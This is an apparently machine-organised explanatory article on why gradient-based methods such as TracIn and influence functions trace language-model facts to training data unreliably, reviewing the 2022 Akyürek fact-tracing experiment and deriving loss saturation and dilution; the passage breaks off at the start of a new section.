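# Why gradients are an unreliable guide to where a language model's knowledge comes from and where it is stored

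## What a gradient says about a trained model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Given the words "Marie Curie was born in", a good model puts most of the probability on "Warsaw". The model learned that answer from some of the millions of sentences it processed in training, and the answer now depends on a long list of numbers inside the model. Researchers would like to trace such a fact both to the sentences the model learned it from and to the numbers that store it. An engineer whose model gives a wrong birthplace wants to find the bad source, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add in *Under the Influence* that owners of training data could use such a trace to claim credit or payment.

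Many of the tools for this work rely on gradients, which training software already computes. Gradient tracing means using gradients to attribute a model's output to particular training examples, layers or parameters. The prompt and answer being investigated are called the query.

### Parameters, loss and the gradient

The numbers inside the model are its parameters. They are arranged in layers, which are stages of calculation that each transform the previous stage's output. The model in Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, has 580 million parameters in a 12-layer design, which is small by present standards.

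Training adjusts the parameters so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. Language models use the cross-entropy loss. When exactly one answer is right, it comes down to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\text{right answer})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. Training makes many small adjustments to the parameters, and engineers save copies of them, called checkpoints, along the way.

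The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. A training step computes the gradient and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction, changing them by $-\eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

What the gradient tells a researcher about a trained model is the content of one formula, the first-order approximation:

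$$L(\theta + d) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta) \cdot d$$

The symbol $d$ stands for a proposed change to the parameters. The dot is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. So anyone who has the gradient can predict the loss after any small change without running the model again.

The approximation is reliable only when $d$ is small, because its error grows roughly with the square of the length of $d$. For example, suppose a toy model has a single parameter $w$ and gives "Warsaw" the probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0$ the loss is 0.693 and the slope is −0.5. If $w$ increases by 0.1, the formula predicts a loss of 0.643, close to the true value of 0.644. If $w$ increases by 4, the formula predicts −1.307, which is impossible because this loss cannot fall below zero, and the true value is 0.018. The slope is correct in both cases, but it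 describes how the loss changes only near $w = 0$.

Dot products can also compare two gradients, and the result depends on their lengths as well as their directions. It equals the length of one, times the length of the other, times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same direction). Suppose a query has the gradient (3, 4), and two training examples have the gradients (3, 4) and (30, 0). The second example has the larger dot product with the query (90 against 25) because its gradient is longer, even though the first example's gradient points the same way as the query's and has the larger cosine (1 against 0.6). Researchers who divide each gradient by its length before comparing, a step called unit normalisation, are using the cosine.

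### Four questions about one fact

A report that some method has "located" or "traced" the fact about Curie's birthplace can be an answer to any of four questions:

- Which small change to the parameters would alter the answer? The gradient settles this one directly.
- What would removing a component do? Researchers find out by ablation: they delete or replace the output of a layer or a neuron (a single unit within a layer) and run the model again.
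- Which training examples taught the model the fact? The direct test is counterfactual retraining, that is, training again without the chosen examples to see whether the answer changes.
- Where in the parameters is the fact? No single experiment has the standing here that ablation and retraining have for their questions.

The answers can all differ. Suppose that the probability of "Warsaw" is most sensitive to parameters in the last layer that favour the word in every context. The gradient has its largest entries there, but those parameters contain nothing about Curie, and reducing them would also spoil the model's answer about the capital of Poland.

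Ablation in the same model might point to an early layer that joins "Marie" and "Curie" into one name. Removing that layer makes the model get her birthplace wrong, but also her Nobel Prizes. Ablation can also miss components that carry the fact. If two components in the middle layers each supply "Warsaw" on their own, removing either one doesn't change the answer.

If the corpus contains the same encyclopaedia sentence about Curie's birth fifty times, deleting one copy and retraining would probably leave the answer intact, even though the fifty copies together taught it. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, make this objection to any definition of influence that drops one example at a time. The examples with the highest influence scores also need not state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten top-scoring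 sentences for each fact in a model that they had trained on Wikipedia, and found that 66 per cent named only one of the two entities (in this example, Curie or Warsaw) and 19 per cent named both. These percentages don't show whether the one-entity sentences helped to teach the facts or the scores were wrong.

A common way to check where knowledge is stored is to edit the parameters at the suspected place and see whether the model's answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists three questions that such an experiment alone leaves unanswered: whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether an edit at that place is necessary, and whether it is the best place to edit. If an edit to the sixth layer makes the model answer "Paris", then that layer can override the birthplace, but the ninth layer might do so just as well.

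### Two scores for training examples

Most gradient methods for tracing facts to training data are based on one of two formulas. Both compare the gradient of the query, $q$, with that of a training example, $z$, but they define influence differently.

TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, starts from the history of the training run. Suppose that one training step uses the single example $z$. The step changes the parameters by $d = -\eta \nabla L(\theta, z)$. Putting this $d$ into the first-order approximation for the query shows that the query's loss falls by about

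$$\eta \, \nabla L(\theta, q) \cdot \nabla L(\theta, z)$$

A positive value means that learning from $z$ also improved the model's answer to $q$, and a negative value means that it made the answer worse. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. In research on facts, a "proponent" is a training example that helped teach the model the query's answer, and benchmark builders usually give the label to examples that state the fact.

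Adding up these contributions over every step that used $z$ would give its total effect. In the exact version, which measures the real change in loss at each step, the totals for all training examples add up to the whole fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. It is a neat piece of bookkeeping, but it requires replaying the entire run. The practical version uses the checkpoints instead:

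$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(\theta_i, q) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_i, z)$$

At each of $k$ checkpoints, the method computes the query's gradient, which points in the direction that raises the query's loss fastest, and the gradient of the training example $z$ at the same parameters $\theta_i$. Their dot product, times the learning rate $\eta_i$ for that stretch of training, estimates how much a step on $z$ at that point would have lowered the query's loss. The score is the sum of these estimates.

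The formula assigns $z$ a contribution at every checkpoint, whether or not the run trained on $z$ near that checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues point out that one can even compute the score for a text that was never in the training data. The score then describes the effect the text could have had, although the text had no part in producing the model.

Pruthi and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. For 100 random test images, they compared the predicted and actual change in loss at individual training steps and found a correlation of 0.978. This strongly supports the formula when both the steps and the network are small. Real training also departs from the derivation's assumptions of one example per step and plain gradient descent. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls these assumptions unrealistic,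 since training on one example at a time would be far too slow. When a step uses a batch of $b$ examples, TracIn credits each one with its own term, $\eta \, \nabla L(\theta, q) \cdot \nabla L(\theta, z)$, divided by $b$, and these credits add up to the batch's estimated effect.

The influence function starts from a hypothetical change to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from classical statistics. Suppose that training had given $z$ slightly more weight, by an amount $\epsilon$. The best parameters would then lie somewhere else, and for small $\epsilon$ they shift by $-\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$, where $\theta^*$ stands for the final parameters and $H$ is a matrix explained below. The query's gradient converts this shift into a change in the query's loss. Removing $z$ altogether from $n$ examples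 amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Leaving out the constant $1/n$, the score is

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(\theta^*, q)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

With this sign, a positive score means that removing $z$ should make the model worse on the query. Sindlinger and colleagues use this form. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula because they measure the effect of adding weight to $z$, so helpful examples have negative scores in their paper.

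The two gradients are the same objects as in TracIn, except that both come from the final parameters. (The superscript $\top$ turns the first list on its side so that the multiplication works.) The new element is $H$, the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang read its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" that the other training examples put up. Suppose the training loss of a two-parameter model has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Two training examples with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a dot product of 1 with the query's gradient, but their influence scores are 0.1 and 10. The rest of the data constrains the second parameter only weakly, so the second example moves the parameters a hundred times further.

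The derivation assumes that training ended at the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is usually false for neural networks. The size of $H$ is a more immediate obstacle, since it has about 340 quadrillion entries for a model with 580 million parameters. Practical methods therefore replace it with a matrix that takes less computation. Any matrix that a method applies to the gradients before comparing them is called a preconditioner. The simplest choice is to use none, which leaves the plain dot product of two gradients at the final checkpoint, a single term of the TracIn sum.

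### Grading a ranking

Either score, computed for every document in a corpus, puts the documents in order. To judge whether the order is any good, researchers compare it with that of a method that makes no use of the model at all. The usual choice is BM25, a formula from search engines that ranks texts by weighted word overlap. In the version that Akyürek and colleagues use, leaving out a term that is the same for every document and so does not affect the order, the score of document $z$ is

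$$\sum_{t \in q} \log\frac{N+1}{N_t} \cdot \frac{(k_1+1)\, f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|z|}{|z|_{\text{avg}}}\right) + f(z,t)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. The logarithm compares the total number of documents, $N$, with the number that contain the word, $N_t$, so a match on "Curie" adds far more to the score than a match on "was". The fraction rises with $f(z,t)$, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but it levels off, so a tenth "Warsaw" adds little. Documents longer than the average length $|z|_{\text{avg}}$ score somewhat lower. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control these two effects. A sentence saying that Maria Skłodowska came into the world in the Polish capital would score close to zero for the query "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", though it states the same fact.

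Now suppose that some method, gradient-based or not, has ranked a corpus of five documents for the Curie query.

| Rank | Document | States the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warsaw is the capital of Poland. | No |
| 2 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Yes |
| 3 | Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | No |
| 4 | Curie, a native of Warsaw, studied in Paris. | Yes |
| 5 | Chopin grew up in Warsaw. | No |

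Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ documents that are correct. Here precision at 3 is 1/3. Recall at $k$ is the share of all correct documents that appear in the top $k$; two documents state the fact and one of them is in the top three, so recall at 3 is 1/2. At $k = 5$ precision is 2/5 and recall is 1. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct document, in this case 1/2. Its average over a set of queries $Q$ is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR:

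$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

If a method's highest-ranked correct document came second for one query and first for another, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over the two queries would be 0.75. Papers often report such measures multiplied by 100.

MRR depends only on the rank of the first correct document, so moving document 4 to the bottom of the table would not change it. Recall at 10 is low for well-documented facts even with a perfect method, because if a hundred documents state the fact, the top ten can contain only a tenth of them. All three measures also depend on the labels someone entered in the right-hand column of the table. The sentence about Poland's capital counts as an error there, even if it did more than the Curie biography to make this model say "Warsaw".

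### Ranking examples and ranking parts of the model

Training data attribution methods rank training examples, while localisation methods identify a set of layers, neurons or parameters. Different research communities developed the two, with separate vocabularies, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the techniques are largely the same. Data attribution scores each training example for its influence on a given output, and component attribution (their term for the scoring behind localisation) does the same for each part of the model. They divide both kinds of attribution into methods that perturb something and measure the result, and methods that use gradients.

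To perturb the training data, we can leave an example out and retrain the model. TracIn and influence functions are alternatives that take less computation. To perturb a component, we can ablate it. The gradient-based approximation to ablation takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the component's output, rather than the parameters, and multiplies it by the change that the ablation would make. This is the same first-order approximation, with the component's activity in place of $\theta$. If the ablation sets the component's output to zero, then $d$ is the negative of that output, which may not be small.

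## The 2022 fact-tracing experiment of Akyürek and colleagues

Researchers can grade a ranking of training documents only if they know which documents taught the model each fact, and nobody knows this for a model trained on a large crawl of the web. Akyürek and colleagues therefore taught an existing model new facts from a corpus annotated fact by fact. They then looked for the sources with TracIn, with a comparison of the model's internal representations, and with the word-matching formula BM25. BM25 did best on real facts. They attributed much of TracIn's weakness to gradients that had become too small to be informative, but their results only partly support this explanation.

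The paper has two versions, whose main tables report different experiments. The first, *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, focuses on facts the model learned in its original training. The revision, which Akyürek and colleagues published in December 2022, focuses on newly taught facts and adds invented ones.

### Facts with known sources

The model, mT5-base, reads a text with a blank in it and writes the missing words. Its developers had pretrained it (given it a first, general round of training) on a multilingual web corpus that includes Wikipedia. Akyürek and colleagues then fine-tuned it, continuing the training on a smaller body of text.

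That text came from TREx, a collection of encyclopaedia sentences annotated with every fact and the exact position of its subject and object. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the subject is Curie, the object is Warsaw, and the relation is "born in". For each fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues blanked out the subject or the object and trained the model to restore it. This gave them 1,560,453 training examples. Their 31,479 queries came from LAMA, a test set that puts the same facts into fixed templates, such as "Marie Curie was born in" followed by a blank.

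A training sentence counts as a proponent if its annotations include the query's fact, and the average query has 83 proponents. One sentence can yield several examples with different blanks, so its score is that of its highest-scoring example. Akyürek and colleagues named this benchmark FTRACE-TREX. They point out that word matching alone can't solve it, because the sentences vary the names and often express a relation indirectly.

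mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, so it might have learned a fact before it was fine-tuned on the TREx sentences, in which case those sentences could not be the source. Akyürek and colleagues therefore selected the queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, which they call finetune-learned. Later researchers call this approach novel-fact injection. The model had the right answer among its top three for 24.3 per cent of all queries before fine-tuning and 47.42 per cent after 60,000 further training steps. Akyürek and colleagues argue that luck cannot account for a rise of 23 points, though it may explain some of the changed answers.

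Akyürek and colleagues are surely right that TREx as a whole taught the model a great deal, but the labelled sentences may not have taught it each particular fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained a smaller mT5 without any of the labelled sentences for 50 facts, and accuracy on those facts fell by only nine points.

The second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, consists of facts about invented entities, which cannot have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Each entity has several names. Number 2686, for example, appears as "entity-2686", "2686-entity" and with its number in Roman numerals. Each relation also has two phrasings, so a query about what was "given to" an entity may have a proponent with the phrase "was awarded" instead. A method that compares words will miss some of these matches, but by no means all, because a proponent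 may use the same name or phrasing as the query.

### Why the neural scores are upper bounds

TracIn took about 15 minutes per query on graphics processors to score a few hundred candidates, and at that rate the whole corpus would have taken weeks per query. Compressing the gradients would have saved time, but then nobody could have told whether a bad result came from TracIn or from the compression. Akyürek and colleagues instead ranked a small candidate set for each query, made up of:

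- all of the query's proponents
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 examples drawn at random from the corpus.

They added the same-answer examples because they had noticed that influence methods tend to retrieve them.

Leaving documents out can only help a method. In the full corpus, more wrong sentences might rank above the first correct one, and since every correct sentence is already in the candidate set, nothing could move it up. TracIn's MRR on the candidate sets is therefore an upper bound on its MRR for the whole corpus, and the same reasoning applies to recall at 10. BM25's own scores are practically exact, because all of its top 100 are present. (If its first correct sentence ranks below that, the query adds less than 0.01 to the average anyway.)

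So a method that loses to BM25 on the candidate sets would also lose on the full corpus, but one that narrowly wins could still lose there. The scores for TracIn and the other neural methods are only upper bounds on their full-corpus performance, so comparing them doesn't establish which of these methods is better.

### Results on real facts

The TracIn score in these experiments is a modified form of the sum over checkpoints. It uses three checkpoints, chosen so that the loss falls by similar amounts between them, and replaces dot products with cosines. Akyürek and colleagues compute a separate cosine for each block of parameters and add them up, so a block with large gradients cannot dominate the total.

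The embedding method, EMBED, uses no gradients. At every layer, the model represents each word of a text as a list of numbers. EMBED averages these lists over the words of the text and scores each training example by the cosine between its average and the query's. A crude baseline, Random-Target, scores an example 1 if it has the same answer as the query and 0 otherwise.

These are the MRR scores, multiplied by 100, on the finetune-learned queries:

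| Method | Fine-tuned model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (no model) | 77.55 ± 1.50 | 77.55 ± 1.50 |
| TracIn | 48.56 ± 4.40 | 62.38 ± 1.99 |
| EMBED | 64.29 ± 1.32 | 60.59 ± 1.13 |
| TracIn and EMBED added together | 58.52 ± 3.83 | 67.66 ± 0.22 |
| Random-Target (no model) | 14.50 ± 0.95 | 14.50 ± 0.95 |

For TracIn, the columns refer to checkpoints from fine-tuning and from pretraining. The error bars are standard deviations over three random samples of 200 queries, so they reflect how much the score depends on the choice of queries but not how much it would vary if the model were retrained.

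On MRR, BM25 scores about ten points higher than the best neural method, an ensemble of TracIn and EMBED. The candidate sets favour the neural methods, so a fairer comparison would not erase this lead. On recall at 10, the ensemble scores 61.72 and BM25 scores 60.89, although Akyürek and colleagues write that BM25 wins on both measures. This difference is little evidence that the ensemble is better, because its score is an upper bound and BM25's is exact.

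The pretraining column is strange given how TracIn is derived. At those checkpoints, mT5 had not yet trained on the TREx examples, so the effects TracIn computes are hypothetical. Yet they identify the labelled sentences better than gradients from the fine-tuning run that actually used those examples. The difference is almost 14 points, far outside the error bars. There is no clear difference between TracIn with pretraining checkpoints and EMBED.

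Akyürek and colleagues also measured how high each method ranks the first sentence that shares the query's subject, its relation or its object, and these scores suggest what goes wrong with the fine-tuning checkpoints. With those checkpoints, TracIn scores 99.53 for matching the answer but only 49.16 for matching the subject. With pretraining checkpoints, it scores 86.49 and 63.98. For the Curie query, this would mean that the fine-tuning gradients almost always rank a sentence about Warsaw first, but often one about somebody else. (These figures assume that the column headings in the revised version slipped by one place. They seem to have done so because Random-Target, which matches the answer by construction, scores 98 under "object" in the first version and under "subject" in the revision.)

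The first version of the paper includes an example of this failure. For a query about the language of the painter Karel van Mander, with the answer "Dutch", TracIn's top three sentences were about Hungarian refugees in Dutch homes, a church with a Dutch name, and a Surinamese writer who wrote in Dutch, and none mentioned van Mander. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't count sentences that taught a fact indirectly, for instance as one step in an inference. But after reading the errors, they judged that most retrieved passages had no such connection to the query.

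### How much the settings matter

TracIn's result depends on several choices that its basic formula leaves open. The first version of the paper tests each choice by fixing it and retuning the others, so each row below shows TracIn's best result with that setting. These runs used pretraining checkpoints and queries that the model had learned in pretraining, so the starting figure differs from those above.

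| Setting | MRR | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best configuration | 53.21 ± 0.49 | 42.61 ± 2.71 |
| No Adafactor rescaling | 46.67 ± 1.60 | 34.34 ± 3.48 |
| No unit normalisation | 31.23 ± 5.27 | 23.78 ± 2.72 |
| One checkpoint instead of three | 50.96 ± 0.91 | 40.82 ± 2.68 |
| End-of-sequence token included | 34.13 ± 6.14 | 24.99 ± 3.68 |

Unit normalisation has the largest effect. Removing it lowers TracIn's MRR by 22 points, presumably because a few training examples with very large gradients can dominate the dot products, as Akyürek and colleagues warn.

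Adafactor, the optimiser used to train the model, turns gradients into parameter updates. It divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's usual size. TracIn's derivation uses raw gradients, but the training steps used these rescaled ones, so the formula should use them too. This change adds about 6.5 points.

The end-of-sequence token is a marker that tells the model where its answer stops. In the paper's first version, including this token in the loss lowers the score by 19 points, probably because every training answer ends with the same marker, which adds a similar component to every gradient and makes unrelated examples look alike. The revised version reports that the same change raises TracIn's recall at 10 with fine-tuning checkpoints to 68.98, well above BM25. Given the large drop in the first version, this figure seems likely to be a misprint.

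Using one checkpoint instead of three makes little difference. The revised version repeats this test on finetune-learned queries and gives the score for each checkpoint separately:

| MRR with | Fine-tuning run | Pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 49.07 ± 4.67 | 54.77 ± 1.26 |
| Second checkpoint | 47.30 ± 2.88 | 62.98 ± 1.01 |
| Third checkpoint | 48.69 ± 5.19 | 60.29 ± 3.34 |
| All three | 48.56 ± 4.40 | 62.38 ± 1.99 |

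The differences in the fine-tuning column are all smaller than the error bars, so they give no reason to prefer any one checkpoint or the sum of all three. In the pretraining column, only the first checkpoint stands out, and it is worse than the others. The recall figures in the same table don't help, because they exactly duplicate the single-checkpoint MRR figures, including the error bars. The revised paper's summary of how recall changes with a single checkpoint relies on these mistaken figures.

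### The embedding layer wins the layer sweep

Akyürek and colleagues also varied which layers' gradients went into the TracIn score. Because the score is a sum over blocks of parameters, they could try many combinations without running the model again. The embedding layer alone gave better results than any other combination they tried, including the sum over all layers. This layer is the table at the bottom of the model, with one row of parameters for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. For EMBED, too, the output of the embedding layer worked best.

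This was a surprise, since most earlier work had used only the last layer. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) had reported the same result for TracIn in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*. They attribute it to a "cancellation effect" that makes influence scores too high in the later layers, and argue that the effect is weaker in the first layer.

The arithmetic of the embedding table gives some idea of what the winning score measures. A text uses only the rows for the words it contains, so its gradient is zero in all the other rows. Write $g_q(w)$ for the query's gradient in the row for word $w$, and $g_z(w)$ for the training example's. Their dot product over the whole table $E$ is then

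$$\nabla_E L(q) \cdot \nabla_E L(z) = \sum_{w \in q \cap z} g_q(w) \cdot g_z(w)$$

Only words that occur in both texts contribute to the score, so a query and a training example with no words or markers in common would score exactly zero, whatever they meant. The best version of TracIn resembles BM25 in that both add up contributions from shared words, but BM25 weights each word by its rarity, while TracIn uses the gradients.

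Akyürek and colleagues take EMBED's preference for the lowest layer as a sign that it works mostly by lexical similarity. They don't conclude the same about TracIn, because the error signal that reaches the embedding table has passed back through every layer and so depends on the context. The values in each row of the table's gradient do depend on context, but the comparison is still restricted to words that the two examples share. This can mislead, as in one of their printed examples, "Kenneth Leighton plays" with the answer "piano". TracIn's top three results mentioned Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Bray and a church on Leighton Road, while BM25 returned sentences about the composer Kenneth Leighton.

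The sweep used queries that the model had learned between pretraining checkpoints, so it doesn't establish that the embedding layer is also the best layer for tracing facts learned in fine-tuning. It gives even less support to the claim that the embedding layer stores the facts. A layer's gradients can help find sentences about Leighton because they reflect his name, regardless of where the model stores the information about his piano playing.

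### Testing the saturation explanation

As the probability a model assigns to an answer approaches one, the loss on that answer approaches zero and its gradient shrinks, an effect called loss saturation. Akyürek and colleagues argue that this is a particular problem for TracIn. If the model has already learned a fact when the monitored part of training begins, the query's gradient stays close to zero, and so do all the scores. Unit normalisation restores the gradient's length but may amplify little more than noise.

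The synthetic data seem to support them. On the invented facts, which the model could not have known beforehand, TracIn's MRR is a perfect 100, against 87.69 for BM25. But besides ruling out prior knowledge, FTRACE-SYNTH removes much of the word overlap that BM25 relies on, as well as the dozens of sentences that repeat a typical real fact. The experiment makes all these changes at once, and any of them could have altered the scores.

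EMBED has no loss gradient that could saturate, yet its MRR rises from 64.29 on real facts to 99.58 on invented ones, almost as high as TracIn's. Even Random-Target rises from 14.50 to 36.47. This suggests that saturation isn't the main difference between the two datasets. The synthetic task is evidently easier for methods of every kind, so we can't tell from TracIn's perfect score how much of its trouble on real facts came from saturation. If the synthetic scores also come from reduced candidate sets, TracIn's 100 is an upper bound.

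The choice of checkpoints offers a more direct test. A pretraining checkpoint precedes the learning of a finetune-learned fact, so its gradient should still be large. The 62.38 for pretraining checkpoints against 48.56 for fine-tuning ones is what the saturation account predicts. For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the same account predicts an even worse result from fine-tuning checkpoints, since the model knew these facts before fine-tuning began. An appendix to the revised version has the figures:

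| TracIn's MRR on | Pretraining checkpoints | Fine-tuning checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune-learned facts | 62.38 ± 1.99 | 48.56 ± 4.40 |
| Pretraining-learned facts | 54.45 ± 1.96 | 64.18 ± 2.62 |

Each group of facts is easier to trace with checkpoints from the stage in which the model did not learn it. The second row is hard to reconcile with the simple form of saturation, and also with the logic of TracIn, which implies looking for a fact's sources in the part of training where the loss on that fact fell.

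The reversal could be explained in several ways. "Learned in pretraining" means only that the model's answer went from wrong to right at some point, and a right answer can still have a probability well below 1 and a sizeable gradient. Fine-tuning checkpoints might therefore work well on these facts even if saturation hurts elsewhere. Or the reversal may depend less on when the model learned the facts than on what kind of facts they are. Akyürek and colleagues report that pretraining-learned facts have on average 2.5 times as many proponents as finetune-learned ones, since a model tends to learn frequently mentioned facts first. They warn that direct comparisons between the two groups "may not be informative". EMBED's scores for the fine-tuned model give some support to this warning, dropping from 64.29 on the finetune-learned facts to 51.21 on the pretraining-learned ones.

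Comparing the two scores within a row avoids the problem behind the warning, because both come from the same group of facts. The gaps of 14 and 10 points are therefore evidence that the choice of checkpoints matters. But explaining the reversal by when the model learned the facts requires comparing the two rows, and the warning applies to that comparison.

If saturation built up gradually during fine-tuning, TracIn's single-checkpoint scores should get worse from the first checkpoint to the third, but they stay between 47 and 49. The facts may already have been saturated by the first checkpoint, in which case the explanation could still hold. Akyürek and colleagues don't report the length of the query gradients at each checkpoint, which would have shown whether this was so.

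The first version is even weaker evidence. According to its text, TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints performs "much better" on finetune-learned facts than on pretraining-learned ones, as saturation would predict. But the scores in the accompanying table are 29.49 ± 0.78 and 29.16 ± 1.28, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty. That version left out the Adafactor rescaling for this test, and fine-tuning checkpoints were also the worse choice for pretraining-learned facts, by 29.16 to 46.67. In the revision they are the better choice. This reversal is probably partly due to the settings.

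The 2022 results all come from one small model. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) repeated the FTRACE-TREX test on the even smaller mT5-small and found the same order, with an MRR of 77 for BM25 and 9 for TracIn. Its own gradient-based method reached 42. In a later study, Yu and colleagues note that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others, and that nobody can isolate the reasons while the benchmarks differ in several ways at once.

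## Why gradients shrink once a fact is learned

The saturation that Akyürek and colleagues suspected follows from the formula for the loss, which also gives the rate at which gradients shrink as the model grows more confident. The formula also implies that saturation harms the query's gradient less than the gradients of training documents, where it can hide the contribution of the words that state the fact.

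### The factor 1 − p

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For each token $i$ in its vocabulary the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If $y$ is the right token, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

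The derivative of the first term is −1 for the right token's logit and 0 for all the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$ again. The gradient is therefore the model's probabilities minus the target, where the target is 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

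Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and assigns them the probabilities 0.9 (Warsaw), 0.06 (Paris) and 0.04 (Kraków). If "Warsaw" is right, the gradient is (−0.1, 0.06, 0.04). If further training moves the probabilities to 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, the gradient becomes (−0.01, 0.006, 0.004), which has the same direction and a tenth of the length. Dividing either gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right word, gives (−1, 0.6, 0.4).

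That quotient is the gradient of another loss, the negative log-odds:

$$L_{\text{NLO}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -z_y + \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}$$

The parameters affect both losses only through the logits, so the same relation holds for the parameter gradients:

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\, \nabla L_{\text{NLO}}$$

Yu and colleagues derive this identity and add a bound. Measured in the logits, the log-odds gradient always has a length between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, however confident the model is. The cross-entropy gradient therefore has to vanish as $p$ approaches 1. (A log-odds gradient in the parameters can still be short for another reason, for instance if the logits barely respond to the parameters.)

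| Probability of the right token | Cross-entropy loss | Factor 1 − p | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

### Why the query suffers less

When the query's answer is a single token, the factor $1 - p$ multiplies the query's whole gradient, so it cannot reorder documents at a single checkpoint, except through rounding errors. For example, if three documents have dot products of 3, 2 and −1 with the log-odds gradient, then at $p = 0.999$ their cross-entropy scores are 0.003, 0.002 and −0.001, which are in the same order. The inverse Hessian in an influence function doesn't change this, and unit normalisation cancels the factor altogether.

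The shrinkage can matter when a method adds up several checkpoints, as TracIn does. At a checkpoint where the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2, the factor $1 - p$ is 0.8, which is 800 times its value at $p = 0.999$. The sum then depends almost entirely on the earlier checkpoint. This fits TracIn's logic, because most of the learning was still to come. Unit normalisation removes the difference, so the later checkpoint counts as much as the earlier one, even though the model had almost nothing left to learn by then.

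Multi-token answers are another exception. Each token has its own factor, so the query's gradient mostly reflects the parts of the answer the model is still unsure about.

### How the answer gets lost in a document

A training document contains many tokens, and its loss is usually the average of their losses. If $g_t$ stands for the log-odds gradient of token $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens, the document's cross-entropy gradient is

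$$\nabla L(z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-p_t)\, g_t$$

Suppose that a document of 100 tokens states Curie's birthplace. The model predicts "Warsaw" with a probability of 0.99 and each of the other 99 tokens with a probability of 0.3. The answer has a weight of 0.01 in the sum, and every other token has a weight of 0.7. If the log-odds gradients are equally long, the answer's share of the total weight is

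$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 99 \times 0.7} \approx 0.00014$$

or about 0.014 per cent. With equal weights it would be 1 per cent. Yu and colleagues call the loss of the relevant evidence in a document's average "dilution".

Such a small share is a problem because, in practice, the other tokens' gradients will match the query's slightly by chance. Suppose the answer token's log-odds gradient has a dot product of 1 with the query's gradient, while the other 99 have dot products of 0.01, positive or negative at random. After weighting by $1-p$, the answer adds 0.01 to the score. The other contributions mostly cancel, but typically leave a remainder of about 0.07 ($0.7 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{99}$), so the noise is about seven times as large as the signal. With unweighted log-odds gradients, the answer adds 1 and the noise is about 0.1.

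Normalising the document's gradient does not help, because it divides the finished sum by a single number. This scales the answer's contribution and the noise equally, so the answer still has 0.014 per cent of the weight. Unit normalisation corrects for differences in gradient length between documents, but this imbalance is between tokens of the same document. Normalising each token's gradient before summing would remove the imbalance, but it would also erase every other difference in length between the tokens' gradients.

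### Known before, learned by the end, or taught many times

A short gradient for Curie's birthplace, measured at the end of training, is compatible with three different histories.

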